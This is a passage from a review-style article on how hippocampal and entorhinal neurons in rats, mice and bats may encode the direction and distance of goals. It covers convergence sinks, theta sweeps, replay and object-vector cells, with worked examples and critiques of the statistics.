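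The exact position of a sink is also uncertain. If a place field is 40 centimetres wide and the sink is one metre from its centre, the direction of the sink changes by only about 23 degrees as the rat crosses the field from side to side, and the sink's position has to be estimated from that small change. Ormond and O'Keefe checked the positions using a different correction for head direction, which discarded surplus spikes. The strength of tuning hardly changed (r = 0.91), but the sinks' coordinates agreed only moderately between the two methods (r = 0.55 and 0.51). The average position of many sinks should therefore carry more weight than the position of any one.

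### Where the sinks lay

Of the 456 place cells, 142 (31 per cent) had a significant sink. The share ranged from 24 to 39 per cent across the rats, so the result did not come mainly from one animal, as it did for the bats' hidden goals. The sinks were scattered over the maze and beyond its edge, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal. They were closer to the goal than to its mirror image on the other side of the maze, and the positions of the cells' place fields did not explain the clustering. Most cells fired most when the sink was roughly ahead of the rat, though some did so when it was to the side or behind.

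Preferred points might cluster near the goal simply because the animal visits it often. But LaChance, Gross and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search on cortical neurons for *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* and found that the preferred points did not cluster at the goal.

Head-direction tuning is a more serious alternative explanation. A distant point lies in nearly the same compass direction from anywhere on the maze, so a cell tuned only to north would seem to have a sink beyond the northern edge. All 142 cells were more sharply tuned to their sinks than to allocentric head direction, but that comparison is biased towards the sink because it compares the best of 986 values with a single one. Ormond and O'Keefe therefore simulated cells with only noisy head-direction tuning and analysed them the same way. The sink's advantage was much larger in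 the real cells than in the simulated ones. Excluding the 45 cells with sinks off the maze also changed the results little.

The cells can point to the goal as a group even if no individual cell does. Ormond and O'Keefe gave each cell an arrow on each platform, in the average direction the rat faced when the cell fired, with a length that depended on the cell's firing rate and how sharply it was tuned there. When they added the arrows on each platform, the sums converged on a point close to the goal in every rat. A brain area that received input from all these cells could therefore get the goal's direction, even though most of the cells pointed to other locations.

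The evidence that the same cells encode distance is much weaker. Ormond and O'Keefe fitted models that predicted each cell's spikes from the sink's egocentric direction, its allocentric direction and its distance from the rat. In 81 of the 142 cells, the best model included distance and at least one of the directions, which together specify the sink's location. But an ordinary place cell will appear to encode distance and allocentric direction from any fixed point, and the models did not include position as a competing variable. *Honeycomb maze reveals role of hippocampus in navigation decisions* (2022), the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's announcement of the results, goes further than this analysis allows when it states that place cells report the distance to the goal.

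### Moving the goal and removing it

If the sinks are related to the goal, they should move when the goal moves. On a later day the rats ran 13 trials to a familiar goal, then some easy trials in which every available choice led towards a new goal, then 13 ordinary trials to the new goal. One rat failed to switch goals at its first attempt and succeeded only after brief sessions on six further days. Another kept returning to the old goal, and Ormond and O'Keefe left it out of the comparison.

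In the other four rats, 109 of 331 place cells (33 per cent) had sinks before the switch and 81 of 347 (23 per cent) had them afterwards. The two groups were mostly different cells. The old sinks lay closer to the old goal and the new ones closer to the new goal, and the new sinks kept moving towards the new goal as the trials continued.

Only 28 cells had a sink both before and after the goal changed, and 18 of those sinks moved towards the new goal. This is the less convincing part of the result, because sinks that start clustered round one goal and then scatter at random will often land nearer to the other. The whole population of sinks also became denser round the new goal, which random scattering would not cause.

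The place fields of cells with sinks had clustered round the original goal but, unlike the sinks, shifted only slightly towards the new one after the switch. A cell's place field and its directional tuning can therefore change at different speeds, which makes it difficult to explain the sinks as a side effect of place fields gathering at a rewarded spot.

In the same session as the navigation task, the rats also foraged for scattered food with all the platforms raised. Only 51 of 394 place cells (13 per cent) had sinks during foraging, and these did not cluster round the goal of the navigation task. Just 13 cells had sinks in both tasks, and the positions of each cell's two sinks were unrelated. Ormond and O'Keefe attribute the change to the many random sources of food, but acknowledge that the layout of the maze changed too. A foraging rat also does not turn in circles on a small platform,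 so its spikes come in a different pattern. The shuffle tests deal imperfectly with bursts, so this difference may explain some of the drop from 31 to 13 per cent.

### The fantail

On the honeycomb maze, often neither of the raised platforms lies in the goal's direction, so knowing that direction is not enough and the rat has to rank the alternatives. For each direction the rat faced relative to the goal, Ormond and O'Keefe divided the total number of spikes from all the cells with sinks by the time the rat spent facing that way. This combined firing rate was highest when the rat faced the goal and fell steadily as it turned away to either side. When the rates are drawn as arrows of proportional length from the rat's position, they form a fan shape, which Ormond and O'Keefe call a fantail.

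Here is how a rat could use it. The rates below are invented, but they fall with angle as the recorded ones did.

| Angle between head direction and goal direction | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spikes per second per cell | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The goal is 1 metre away. Two platforms rise, one 30 degrees to the left of the goal's direction and the other 90 degrees to the right. The cells fire at 1.8 spikes per second when the rat looks towards the left platform and 1.0 when it looks towards the right one, so the rat should go left. This is the correct choice because, with steps of about 20 centimetres, the left platform is 83 centimetres from the goal and the right one is 102. If the platforms had risen 60 and 120 degrees to the right, the rates would have been 1.4 and 0.7, and the rat should take the one at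 60 degrees, which is again closer.

If the whole fan is rotated 60 degrees to the right, the cells fire most when the rat faces 60 degrees to the right of the goal. The left platform is then 90 degrees from the peak and the right one 30 degrees, so the rates are 1.0 and 1.8, and a rat following the same rule goes the wrong way.

Wood and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme, in which the brain projects each available step onto the direction of the goal and chooses the step with the larger projection. The difference between the projections grows with the angle between the two platforms, so choices should become easier as the angle increases. The rats' accuracy fit this prediction only loosely. They chose correctly 85.8 per cent of the time with the platforms 60 degrees apart, 86.9 per cent at 120 degrees and 92.8 per cent at 180 degrees. When the correct platform is in line with the goal,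 the difference between the projections grows twice as much from 60 to 120 degrees as from 120 to 180, but most of the improvement came between 120 and 180 degrees.

The fantail's combined firing rate shows how far the rat's head is turned from the goal but not to which side, because 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right give about the same rate. To compare platforms, the rat also has to face each one in turn or have faced that way recently, which it could do by scanning during the waiting periods. How the brain would store the rates and turn the comparison into a step is unknown.

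The rule also considers only the next step. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre presented the ranking as how animals reach a goal when the direct path is blocked. On the honeycomb maze, at least one available step always brings the rat closer, so a rat that keeps taking the best available direction never gets stuck. In a room with a long wall, the same rule could keep an animal stuck against the wall with its goal on the other side, because the way round would begin with steps in directions that rank poorly. The recordings show a solution to one-step detours, the only kind the maze required.

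### Before a wrong choice

If rats use this signal, it should be worse before they make mistakes. Ormond and O'Keefe compared correct and wrong choices in two 4-second windows, one before the next platforms began to rise and one shortly before the rat stepped across. In both windows, cells with sinks fired less in the direction of the goal before a wrong choice than before a correct one. The fantail pointed towards the goal before correct choices and had rotated away from it before wrong ones. The rat could not know in the earlier window which platforms it would be offered, so a difficult pair of platforms can't explain the difference in that window.

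A lapse of attention might cause both the weak signal and the mistake. Ormond and O'Keefe found that the rats spent more time looking away from the goal before errors. In the same recordings, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in behaviour during the waits, except that the rats made more errors when they were farther from the goal. Because these cells' place fields gathered near the goal, the cells may fire less far from it regardless of the rat's next choice, so distance could explain part of the drop in firing before errors. The rotation of the fantail is harder to explain by distance. The evidence is correlational, and the statistics treat 142 cells as independent although they came from only five rats and many fired at the same time.

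### Reference points without a goal

Three years earlier, Jercog, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019), in *Heading direction with respect to a reference point modulates place-cell activity*, had reported something similar in mice that had no goal to remember. Twelve mice foraged in a box 50 centimetres square while the researchers recorded from CA1, and 697 neurons gave enough data to analyse. For each neuron they divided its firing rate at a given place and heading by its average rate at that place, which removes the place field and leaves only the effect of heading. They then fitted the curve

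$$R = a + g\cos(\theta - \theta_p)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the mouse's heading and the line to a reference point, $\theta_p$ is the angle the neuron prefers, $g$ is the strength of the effect, and $a$ corrects for uneven sampling of directions. The fit chose $g$, $\theta_p$ and the two coordinates of the point. So instead of checking a grid of candidates, a computer adjusted the point's position until the curve matched the data best.

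By their test, 56 per cent of the neurons were significantly tuned to a reference point. The points lay inside the box for 64 per cent of all the neurons, just outside it for 7 per cent and far away for 29 per cent. Neurons with distant points are in effect tuned to compass direction, and many of those points lay towards the door of the room. The points inside the box did not mark any particular feature, and their positions were unrelated to the neurons' place fields.

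Jercog and colleagues report that the preferred angles clustered at zero, meaning that the neurons responded to movement straight towards the point. This clustering is less informative than it seems, because the strength $g$ was negative in 38 per cent of the neurons. A neuron with $\theta_p = 0$ and a negative $g$ fires least when the mouse heads for the point and most when it heads directly away.

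The 56 per cent is not comparable with the 13 per cent that Ormond and O'Keefe found in foraging rats. Jercog and colleagues used the direction of movement because their measurements of head direction were too noisy, and they shuffled their data by randomly swapping headings between moments in the session. This destroys the smooth changes of a real heading, which makes the test easier to pass than a shift in time would. Adding the reference point also improved the model only modestly, increasing the variance in firing it explained by an average of about 12 per cent of what place alone explained.

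The mouse study does show that tuning to a point in space can arise without a goal, so a sink alone is not evidence of a goal code. The evidence for a goal code in the rats is that the sinks clustered around the goal and followed it when it moved. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* predicts that mice will start with randomly directed sinks while they forage, and that the sinks will line up with the animals' routes once they have learned to run from a fixed start to hidden food. If so, this would connect the two findings.

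The two groups also interpret the tuning differently. Jercog and colleagues regard it as a general influence on CA1 neurons, present to varying degrees across the whole population. Ormond and O'Keefe leave open whether cells with sinks are a distinct type or place cells that can switch the tuning on and off. Their results fit switching better, since only 13 cells had sinks in both tasks and most of the sinks near the new goal belonged to cells that previously had none. Yu and colleagues suggest that the sinks may be a by-product of theta sweeps, rapid runs of place-cell activity that trace paths outwards from the rat.

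## Rapid sequences of place-cell activity that run towards the goal

While a rat moves about, the electrical field in its hippocampus rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. As the rat runs through a place cell's field, the cell fires late in the theta cycle at first and then earlier in each following cycle. O'Keefe and Michael Recce reported this effect, called phase precession, in 1993. Burgess, who was working with them, realized that within a single cycle, cells with fields behind the rat therefore fire first and cells with fields ahead of it fire last. In these theta sweeps, the position that the active cells represent moves from just behind the rat to just in front of it, about eight times a second.

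Sweeps reach farther when the reward is farther away, and at a fork in a maze they often run down one arm and then the other. Burgess points out that on narrow tracks the direction of movement is hard to separate from the direction of the goal, so neither finding shows that sweeps point at a goal. Yu and colleagues therefore returned to the honeycomb-maze recordings, where the two directions often differ.

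### Decoding position from a sixth of a theta cycle

Seeing a sweep requires estimating the represented position many times within about a tenth of a second. Yu and colleagues first measured each cell's average firing rate $f_i(x)$ at every position $x$ on the maze, in squares of about 5 centimetres. They then took a short time window $\Delta t$, counted the spikes $s_i$ that each cell fired in it, and looked for the position that made those counts most likely:

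$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \left[\prod_i \big(\Delta t\, f_i(x)\big)^{s_i}\right] \exp\left(-\Delta t \sum_i f_i(x)\right)$$

The product is large at positions where the cells that fired usually fire a lot. The exponential lowers the score of positions where the population as a whole usually fires a lot, which matters when most cells did not fire. The formula assumes that cells fire independently and that every position is equally likely before the spikes are observed.

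Suppose there are only two cells and three possible places. In a 20-millisecond window, cell A is silent and cell B fires once.

| Place | Usual rate of A (spikes per second) | Usual rate of B (spikes per second) | Probability after one spike from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rat stands | 20 | 1 | 4% |
| 20 cm towards the window | 5 | 5 | 23% |
| 40 cm towards the window | 1 | 20 | 73% |

If the decoder places the rat 40 centimetres from where it is standing, the hippocampus might be representing a place the rat is not in, or a stray spike might have caused an error. Any single decoded position is therefore unreliable. The decoder's median error was 13 centimetres even with 200-millisecond windows, and the windows within a sweep are about a tenth as long.

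Yu and colleagues decoded position in windows of 60 degrees of theta phase, which last 14 to 28 milliseconds, and moved the window forward 15 degrees at a time. From each theta cycle they kept the longest run of positions that moved outwards, if it lasted at least half the cycle. An arrow from the first position in the run to the last defines the sweep. If the run starts 5 centimetres south of the rat and ends 12 centimetres east and 11 north of it, the arrow covers 12 centimetres east and 16 north, so the sweep is 20 centimetres long and its allocentric direction is 53.1 degrees north of east. A second arrow, from the rat to the start of the run, gives the initial offset.

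### Sweeps towards a goal the rat could not walk straight to

Yu and colleagues recorded 137,651 sweeps from the five rats, using roughly a hundred place cells in each rat. For every sweep, they calculated the angles between its direction and the directions of the goal, the rat's movement and the rat's head. They then used the mean resultant length to measure how tightly each set of angles clustered.

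The direction of the sweeps matched the direction of the goal most closely, the rat's direction of movement less closely and its head direction only weakly. This was clearest when a rat walked away from its goal. The decoded positions then ran from in front of the rat to behind it, whereas a sweep that simply ran ahead of the rat would have pointed away from the goal. Movement still mattered, because sweeps clustered more tightly around the goal's direction when the rat was walking towards it.

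Sweeps were also longer when the goal was farther away, so their length might carry information about distance. However, length also increased with running speed and with the strength of the theta rhythm, so a brain area could not determine the distance from sweep length alone.

If place fields clustered around the goal, or if cells tuned to the goal's direction fired extra spikes late in each cycle, the decoder could produce goalward sweeps from changes in firing rate alone. Yu and colleagues found no excess firing at the goal across the whole population. After a statistical model accounted for position and head direction, 23 per cent of the neurons still responded to egocentric goal direction. These cells fired at about the same rate during sweeps towards the goal as during other sweeps. The goal bias therefore comes from the order in which the cells fire.

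The shape of the maze is harder to rule out as an explanation. A decoder can place the rat only on the maze, so when the rat is near the edge, most of the possible positions lie inwards. If the goal also lies inwards, noisy decoding will tend to produce sweeps towards it. This effect should be greatest far from the goal, where the sweeps were longest and pointed at the goal most consistently. Moving the goal is the best check, because the edges of the maze stay where they are. After the switch, sweeps pointed more consistently towards the new goal than towards the old one.

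That check rests on four rats and a one-sided test (t = 2.75, P = 0.022). With three degrees of freedom, P should be about 0.035 one-sided, or 0.07 two-sided. The main comparison has a similar problem. The published P value for goal direction over movement direction, 0.0016, fits a test with eight degrees of freedom, but a paired comparison of five rats has four. The published t of 4.65 then gives a P value of about 0.01. For the difference between movement and head direction, P rises from 0.012 to about 0.03. The ranking of the three directions still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. Yu and colleagues also fitted models to individual sweeps, accounting for each rat contributing thousands of them, and again found that the goal's direction had the strongest influence.

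The link with behaviour is also borderline. During the last five seconds of each wait, before the next two platforms rose, sweeps clustered more tightly round the goal's direction if the rat then chose correctly. The comparison used 24,200 sweeps before correct choices and 7,938 before errors. Errors were more common far from the goal, where sweeps were better aligned, so distance would have hidden the effect rather than caused it. The one-sided P value was 0.031 after a correction for distance (about 0.06 two-sided), and 0.014 when the researchers instead matched the two groups for distance. Because the comparison holds distance constant, it also counts against the shape of the maze as an explanation.

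The direction of a sweep did not predict which way the rat would later turn or walk, so the sweeps were unlikely to be plans for the next movement. This fits the task, since the rats did not yet know which platforms they would get.

### An open floor, and two readings of the same recordings

Yu and colleagues checked the result in a different task, using recordings from four rats that Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) had reported in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. The rats were on a "cheeseboard", an open floor 2 metres square with 36 small wells. One well, the home well, held chocolate milk on every second trial and stayed the same all day. On the other trials, the milk was in a well that the rat could not predict, so the rats alternated between running to a remembered place and searching.

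Eight sessions gave 85,210 sweeps. On trials to the home well, the sweeps again followed the goal's direction more closely than the direction of movement, but the bias was slight. Yu and colleagues measured alignment by the cosine of the angle between sweep and goal, which is 1 when the two directions agree, 0 on average when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Their estimates imply an average of about 0.16 on home trials, as would happen if one sweep in six pointed exactly at the goal and the rest pointed in random directions. For movement direction, the average was about 0.05. On the searching trials, both were about 0.07.

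An earlier analysis of the same recordings reached the opposite conclusion. In *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, Pfeiffer (2022) reported that theta sequences became longer and cleaner as the rats learned the task, but followed the direction of movement rather than the goal. Because the sequences reached only about 8 centimetres on average, he looked for a goal bias where he thought it most likely to appear, within 25 centimetres of the goal. He included only moments when the rat was running faster than 10 centimetres a second and heading at least 30 degrees away from the goal. In those 1,162 theta cycles, the sequences lined up with movement far better than with the goal.

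The selection of cycles may explain part of the disagreement. On the honeycomb maze, the goal bias was weakest close to the goal, which is the only region Pfeiffer tested. Yu and colleagues included cycles at all distances from the goal and during slower running. They also defined a sweep by its longest outward run, whereas Pfeiffer averaged the same fixed part of every cycle. Applying both measures to the same cycles would show which of these differences matters. Until then, the cheeseboard data add little to the case for goal-directed sweeps, which depends mainly on five rats on one maze.

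### How the model makes a sweep

Yu and colleagues also built a model of the circuit to explain how sweeps could come to point at a goal. It has two layers of simulated neurons. The first is a ring of directional cells, each with its own preferred allocentric direction. Cells with similar preferences excite one another and every cell inhibits all the others, so activity settles into a single "bump" somewhere on the ring. Such a circuit is a continuous attractor, because the bump is stable but can rest at any point. The input $h_i$ to cell $i$ changes as

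$$\tau \frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\, f(h_j) - a_i + I_i^{\text{head}} + I_i^{\text{goal}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how fast the cell responds, $f(h_j)$ is the firing rate of cell $j$, and $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from cell $j$ to cell $i$. The three remaining terms do most of the work.

- $I_i^{\text{head}}$ is strongest for the cell that matches the rat's current heading. It rises and falls with the theta rhythm, and does so more strongly when the rat moves faster.
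- $I_i^{\text{goal}} = A\, e^{-(\psi_i-\alpha)^2/4\gamma^2}$ is strongest for the cell whose preferred direction $\psi_i$ matches the allocentric goal direction $\alpha$. The constants $A$ and $\gamma$ set its strength and width.
- $a_i$ is firing-rate adaptation, a form of fatigue. It builds up while a cell fires and fades slowly afterwards, so activity tends to move away from cells that have just been active.

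The second layer is a sheet of place cells with its own bump of activity. One input holds this bump at the rat's true position, while another pushes it a short way in the direction represented by the most active cells on the ring. In each theta cycle, this push strengthens and then weakens, so the bump slides away from the rat and back again, producing one sweep. In the brain, grid cells probably carry the signal between the two layers, but the simulation connects the layers directly.

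Without the goal input, the simulated sweeps alternate between the left and right of the rat's path, because adaptation makes the directional cells on the side of the last sweep fire less. Vollan and colleagues had recorded this alternation in foraging rats. With the goal input, the sweeps point mostly at the goal and only weakly follow movement or head direction, as in the recordings.

That last match is weak evidence for the model, since Yu and colleagues built the goal's direction into it. The model's other predictions are more informative. For example, when a rat turns on the spot, its place cells should fire more just before its head points at the goal than just after, because sweeps to a goal that the head is still turning towards recruit cells that have not fired recently and are not yet fatigued. The recordings showed this asymmetry.

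The model also predicts that phase precession should reverse when a rat walks away from its goal. A sweep towards the goal then starts with cells whose fields lie ahead of the animal, so each cell should fire later in the cycle, rather than earlier, as the rat moves through its field. The slopes were in the predicted directions in the five rats, but the effect was tiny. In the pooled spikes, the correlation between phase and distance was −0.026 on the way to the goal and 0.007 on the way back.

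### Convergence sinks as a by-product

Yu and colleagues gave the simulated place cells in their model no directional tuning and adjusted no parameters to produce any. Yet when they analysed the simulated cells as Ormond and O'Keefe had analysed real ones, many appeared to have convergence sinks, and these sinks clustered around the goal.

In this explanation, place cells fire more when the rat moves towards the goal because the sweeps then reach cells that have not fired recently and so are less adapted. A rat usually faces the way it is moving, so the cells also fire more when its head points towards the goal. If the rat mostly turns on the spot in a cell's field, that cell can fire most at another angle to the goal, such as 90 degrees. The preferred angle would thus depend on how the animal moved inside the field.

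If this is right, cells with sinks need not be a distinct class. Any place cell could gain a sink while the rat pursues a goal and lose it afterwards, which would explain why few cells in Ormond and O'Keefe's rats kept a sink when the goal or the task changed.

The model does not explain why Jercog and colleagues found neurons tuned to reference points in mice that had no goal. Without a goal input, its sweeps would alternate around the direction of movement. So either some tuning of this kind has another cause, or the analysis of the mice picked up something different. The evidence for the by-product explanation also comes from a simulation. A direct test would disrupt the sweeps while leaving the cells' place fields intact, then check whether the sinks disappeared.

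Even a by-product could be useful. The fantail would still be there for another brain area to use, whatever produced it.

### Where the goal's direction comes from

The model explains how a known direction becomes a sequence of places on the map, but its largest gap is that it does not explain how the rat comes to know that direction, $\alpha$. The simulation computes the true direction from the rat to the goal at every moment and feeds it to the directional cells. In a real brain, some circuit would have to remember the goal's position, compare it with the rat's own position, and update the result with every step.

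Yu and colleagues suggest two possible sources. The retrosplenial cortex has neurons that encode important locations in both egocentric and allocentric terms, and the medial prefrontal cortex synchronises with the hippocampal theta rhythm as animals learn at choice points. The honeycomb recordings came only from CA1, so they cannot distinguish between the two.

Another possibility is that no separate direction signal exists. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* describes a model that stores the goal in the connections from cortex to hippocampus. Activity in a place-cell attractor then drifts to the goal without stored routes or a simulated movement signal. But the model deals with sequences that occur during rest, which differ from theta sweeps.

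### Replay of routes the rat has not taken

When a rat stops, the theta rhythm gives way to sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. Place cells often fire in sequence during a ripple, tracing a path through the environment far faster than the animal could run it. Neuroscientists call this replay because the first sequences they found repeated paths the animal had recently taken.

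Pfeiffer and Foster gave the main early evidence that replay can run to a goal. They decoded 2,028 sequences that occurred while rats paused on the cheeseboard. The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. Those that began while the rat was away from the home well ended there more often than at any of the other 35 wells. When the experimenters chose a new home well the next day, sequences ended most often at that well instead. Time spent at the home well did not explain the result, because sequences did not end unusually often at wells where the rats had spent longer.

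The sequences matched the path the rat took next better than the path it had arrived by. This was also true in the first 19 trials of each day, when every trip home began at a well the rat had not yet started from that day. The match held even when the rat next went somewhere other than home, and the home well then featured less in the sequence. Pfeiffer and Foster concluded that replay could help an animal plan a route it had never taken over familiar ground.

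Pfeiffer's later analysis of the same data complicates the idea of planning. The rats' performance stopped improving at the sixth trial, but the home well became prominent in replay only at the seventh or eighth, so the rats can't have needed those sequences to learn where home was. Earlier in the day, the home well appeared in ripples whose decoded position jumped about without tracing a path. During the learning period, the rats got home sooner after a ripple that included the home well than after one that did not, though the comparison had only 10 ripples of the first kind.

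Other experiments, cited in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, found evidence that replay during pauses often covers previously rewarded places, or places the animal has not visited recently, and does not predict its next choice. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* proposes that replay mainly strengthens and reorganises memories, and helps later behaviour without guiding the next move. Replay towards a goal is compatible with both the evidence and the proposal, since a goal is also a place worth remembering.

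The honeycomb maze provided a new kind of evidence because rats on it could rarely walk straight to the goal. Yu and colleagues decoded 537 bursts of activity from times when a rat was still and at least 50 centimetres from the goal. The sequences tended to run towards the goal, with no detectable relation to head direction, and were longer than theta sweeps. If they had been replays of past journeys, they should have reproduced the zigzags that the platforms imposed.

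Yu and colleagues propose that the hippocampus learns these paths from sweeps. Each sweep activates neighbouring place cells in quick succession, which should strengthen the connections between them, and a ripple could then join several short stretches into one long path. The data fit this proposal but do not test it, because a single goal signal that reached the hippocampus both in motion and at rest would produce the same result. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* suggests something like such a signal, because it reports that activity specific to the current goal persists while the animal is still.

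### Sweeps in bats that lack a steady theta rhythm

Bats have little theta rhythm, so goal-directed sequences could not be a general solution if they depended on it. *3D Hippocampal Place Field Dynamics in Free-Flying Echolocating Bats* reports theta only in short bouts in flying big brown bats. In Egyptian fruit bats, the species in which Sarel and colleagues found goal-direction cells, Forli and colleagues detected theta in only 228 of 2,472 flights.

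Phase precession does not need a regular rhythm. In *Nonoscillatory Phase Coding and Synchrony*, Eliav, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues (2018) found it in the place cells of crawling or still bats, relative to irregular fluctuations of the hippocampal field. According to Forli and colleagues, these fluctuations weaken during flight and the cells' firing no longer follows them.

Egyptian fruit bats beat their wings about eight times a second in flight, close to the rate of theta in rats. Of 875 place cells, 326 (37 per cent) fired preferentially at a certain point in the wing-beat, though a stricter test reduced the share to about 15 per cent. The position decoded from the cells' activity ran ahead of the bat and came back in a regular cycle, much as in rats. These sweeps were less common when the bat turned or when it echolocated more, which Forli and colleagues take as a sign that sampling the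 outside world interferes with internally generated sequences.

It is not clear that the wings drive the sweeps. Sweep frequency and wing-beat frequency were not correlated, although wing-beat frequency varied so little that a relation would have been hard to detect. The bats do show that a brain can produce sweeps without a theta rhythm in the hippocampal field potential. The model of Yu and colleagues could easily accommodate this, because its theta term is a periodic input that any other rhythm of similar frequency could replace.

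Replay in bats is less obviously related to goals than in rats. Forli and colleagues found 2,887 replays in resting bats, and most occurred far from where the replayed flight had started. Only 11 per cent of the forward replays happened close to the take-off point and shortly before or after a take-off, as would be expected if replay served to plan the coming flight. The bats did not preferentially replay their most frequent, most recent or rewarded flights.

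Before anyone had decoded these fast sweeps, Dotson and Yartsev used a simpler method to find a neural code for places ahead of the bat. For each neuron, they shifted the record of the bat's position in time relative to the spikes and looked for the shift that gave the sharpest place map. *A peek inside a flying bat's brain uncovers clues to mammalian navigation* (2021), the University of California's announcement of the study, describes neurons that seemed to have no place tuning until the researchers compared their spikes with the bat's position a second later.

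This method pools every spike from a flight, so it can't distinguish a cell that always fires a fixed time ahead from one that takes part in sweeps. It also compares the spikes only with places the bat later reached, so it tests for a code of the coming route. Forli and colleagues likewise decoded position along the bats' repeated flight paths. On a curved path, their decoder could place the bat farther along the curve but not on a straight line to the landing site.

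The bat data therefore do not show whether sweeps in flight point at a goal. Researchers could test this with flights that pass the landing site on every side, like those Sarel and colleagues recorded, if they recorded enough neurons to decode positions throughout the room within a single wing-beat. They could then see whether the sweeps turn towards the site or stay on the path the bat is about to fly.

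## Cells tuned to the direction and distance of objects

The landing platform in Sarel and colleagues' bat experiment was both an object and the goal, so moving it to test the neurons changed the position of both. The neurons might therefore have been tuned to the platform as an object, whether or not the bat wanted to land on it. This is a serious possibility because neurons tuned to the direction and distance of ordinary objects are common in the areas around CA1.

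Four manipulations can separate an object code from a goal code:

- Take away the object's value but leave it where it is. An object cell keeps its tuning and a goal cell loses it.
- Put the goal at an unmarked spot. A goal cell is tuned to the spot, while an object cell has nothing there to respond to.
- Remove the object. An object cell without memory loses its tuning at once, but a goal cell keeps it for as long as the animal still heads for the place.
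- Switch the goal and leave every object in place. A goal cell's tuning moves to the new goal and an object cell's tuning stays where it was.

Switching the goal is the most informative of these, because nothing the animal can see has changed.

### Object-vector cells in the medial entorhinal cortex

In 2019 the Mosers' laboratory described cells that fire when a mouse is at a certain distance and allocentric direction from an object. The mice searched for cookie crumbs in a box up to a metre across. The box contained no object in the first trial, a tower 5 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres tall in the second, and the same tower in a different place in the third. For example, a cell that fires 20 centimetres north of the tower in the second trial fires 20 centimetres north of the tower's new position in the third.

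For each cell that gained a firing field when the tower appeared, the researchers mapped firing rate against distance and direction from the tower. A cell passed if its maps for the two tower positions resembled each other more than 99 per cent of shuffled maps did, and more than either resembled the map from the empty box. Of 503 cells in eight mice, 98 passed, or about one in five. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex*, a review, gives the share as about 15 per cent.

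Object-vector cells respond to almost any object. The researchers tested 22 of the cells with two to six objects in the box, and a new field appeared in 48 of 49 cell-object pairings. Thirteen cells had fields around objects the mouse had never encountered, on its first visit to a second room. Another 21 cells all responded to a tube fixed to the wall too high for the mouse to reach, so the cells do not just mark obstacles. According to *Visual stimulus features that elicit activity in object-vector cells* (2021), they fire regardless of an object's shape, colour or familiarity, though more readily for taller objects.

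None of these objects offered food or led to any, so the cells cannot be goal cells. They also differ from the bat cells in their reference frame. When the researchers used Sarel and colleagues' method to plot firing against the mouse's heading relative to the object, only 3 of the 98 cells had significant egocentric tuning, and one would be expected by chance. If a mouse 20 centimetres north of the tower turns on the spot, an object-vector cell that fires there keeps firing, whereas a bat cell that prefers the goal straight ahead would stop.

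Most of the bat cells were also tuned to only one of the two goal positions, whereas object-vector cells respond to nearly every object. This difference does not by itself establish a goal code, because object tuning seems to become more selective inside the hippocampus. *The dentate gyrus efficiently converges LEC and MEC inputs into multimodal, highly specific and reliable environmental representations* (2026) reports that many medial entorhinal inputs to the dentate gyrus, the hippocampus's first processing stage, respond to several objects, while the object-tuned granule cells that receive them usually respond to one. A few cells in CA1 itself fire at set distances and directions from some objects but not others. A hippocampal neuron that fires for the platform in one position but not another could therefore still be an object cell.

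### From a landmark to a goal

An object code could also supply a goal code with what it needs. Theorists have proposed that an animal finds a hidden goal by adding two vectors, one from itself to a landmark it can see and one, stored in memory, from the landmark to the goal:

$$\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{o} + \mathbf{m}$$

Suppose a landmark is 30 centimetres east of a rat (the vector $\mathbf{o}$), and the rat remembers that food is 40 centimetres north of the landmark (the vector $\mathbf{m}$). Adding the two vectors places the food 50 centimetres from the rat, at 53.1 degrees anticlockwise from east. If the rat moves, $\mathbf{o}$ changes but $\mathbf{m}$ does not, so the rat can use the same stored vector to find the food's direction from anywhere it can see the landmark.

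The two vectors can be added only if they are in the same reference frame. Object-vector cells already encode the landmark's position in allocentric form, which suits this calculation. But the eyes and whiskers sense that position in egocentric form, so some neurons must represent it that way first.

Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Egocentric coding of external items in the lateral entorhinal cortex*, found candidates for cells tuned to objects when they recorded single neurons in the lateral and medial entorhinal cortex of rats. Many lateral neurons were tuned to an item's egocentric bearing (its direction relative to the animal), while medial neurons tended to represent its allocentric bearing (its direction relative to the environment). The lateral and medial entorhinal cortex, the two main inputs to the hippocampus, thus differ in reference frame as well as in the kind of information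 they carry.

The division between egocentric coding in the lateral entorhinal cortex and allocentric coding in the medial does not hold cleanly for behaviour. Kuruvilla, Wilson and Ainge (2020), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex lesions impair both egocentric and allocentric object–place associations*, lesioned the lateral entorhinal cortex in rats and found that memory for object locations was impaired in both frames. This suggests that the lateral half supplies more than egocentric bearings, or that the medial half cannot supply allocentric ones alone.

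Wang and colleagues' study included items other than objects. *A neural code for egocentric spatial maps in the human medial temporal lobe* (Kunz, Brandt and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work found cells tuned to boundaries, the centre of the environment, objects and spatial goals. This range suggests a general code for external items, including goals. If so, calling a lateral entorhinal neuron tuned to a goal's bearing a goal cell would require testing whether its tuning persists once the rat no longer wants to go there.

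### Vectors to objects that have gone

The tuning of CA1 neurons in bats to a platform behind a curtain showed that CA1 activity can depend on a remembered place. But an animal can remember where something is without it being a goal, as neurons in the subiculum, which receives much of CA1's output, clearly show.

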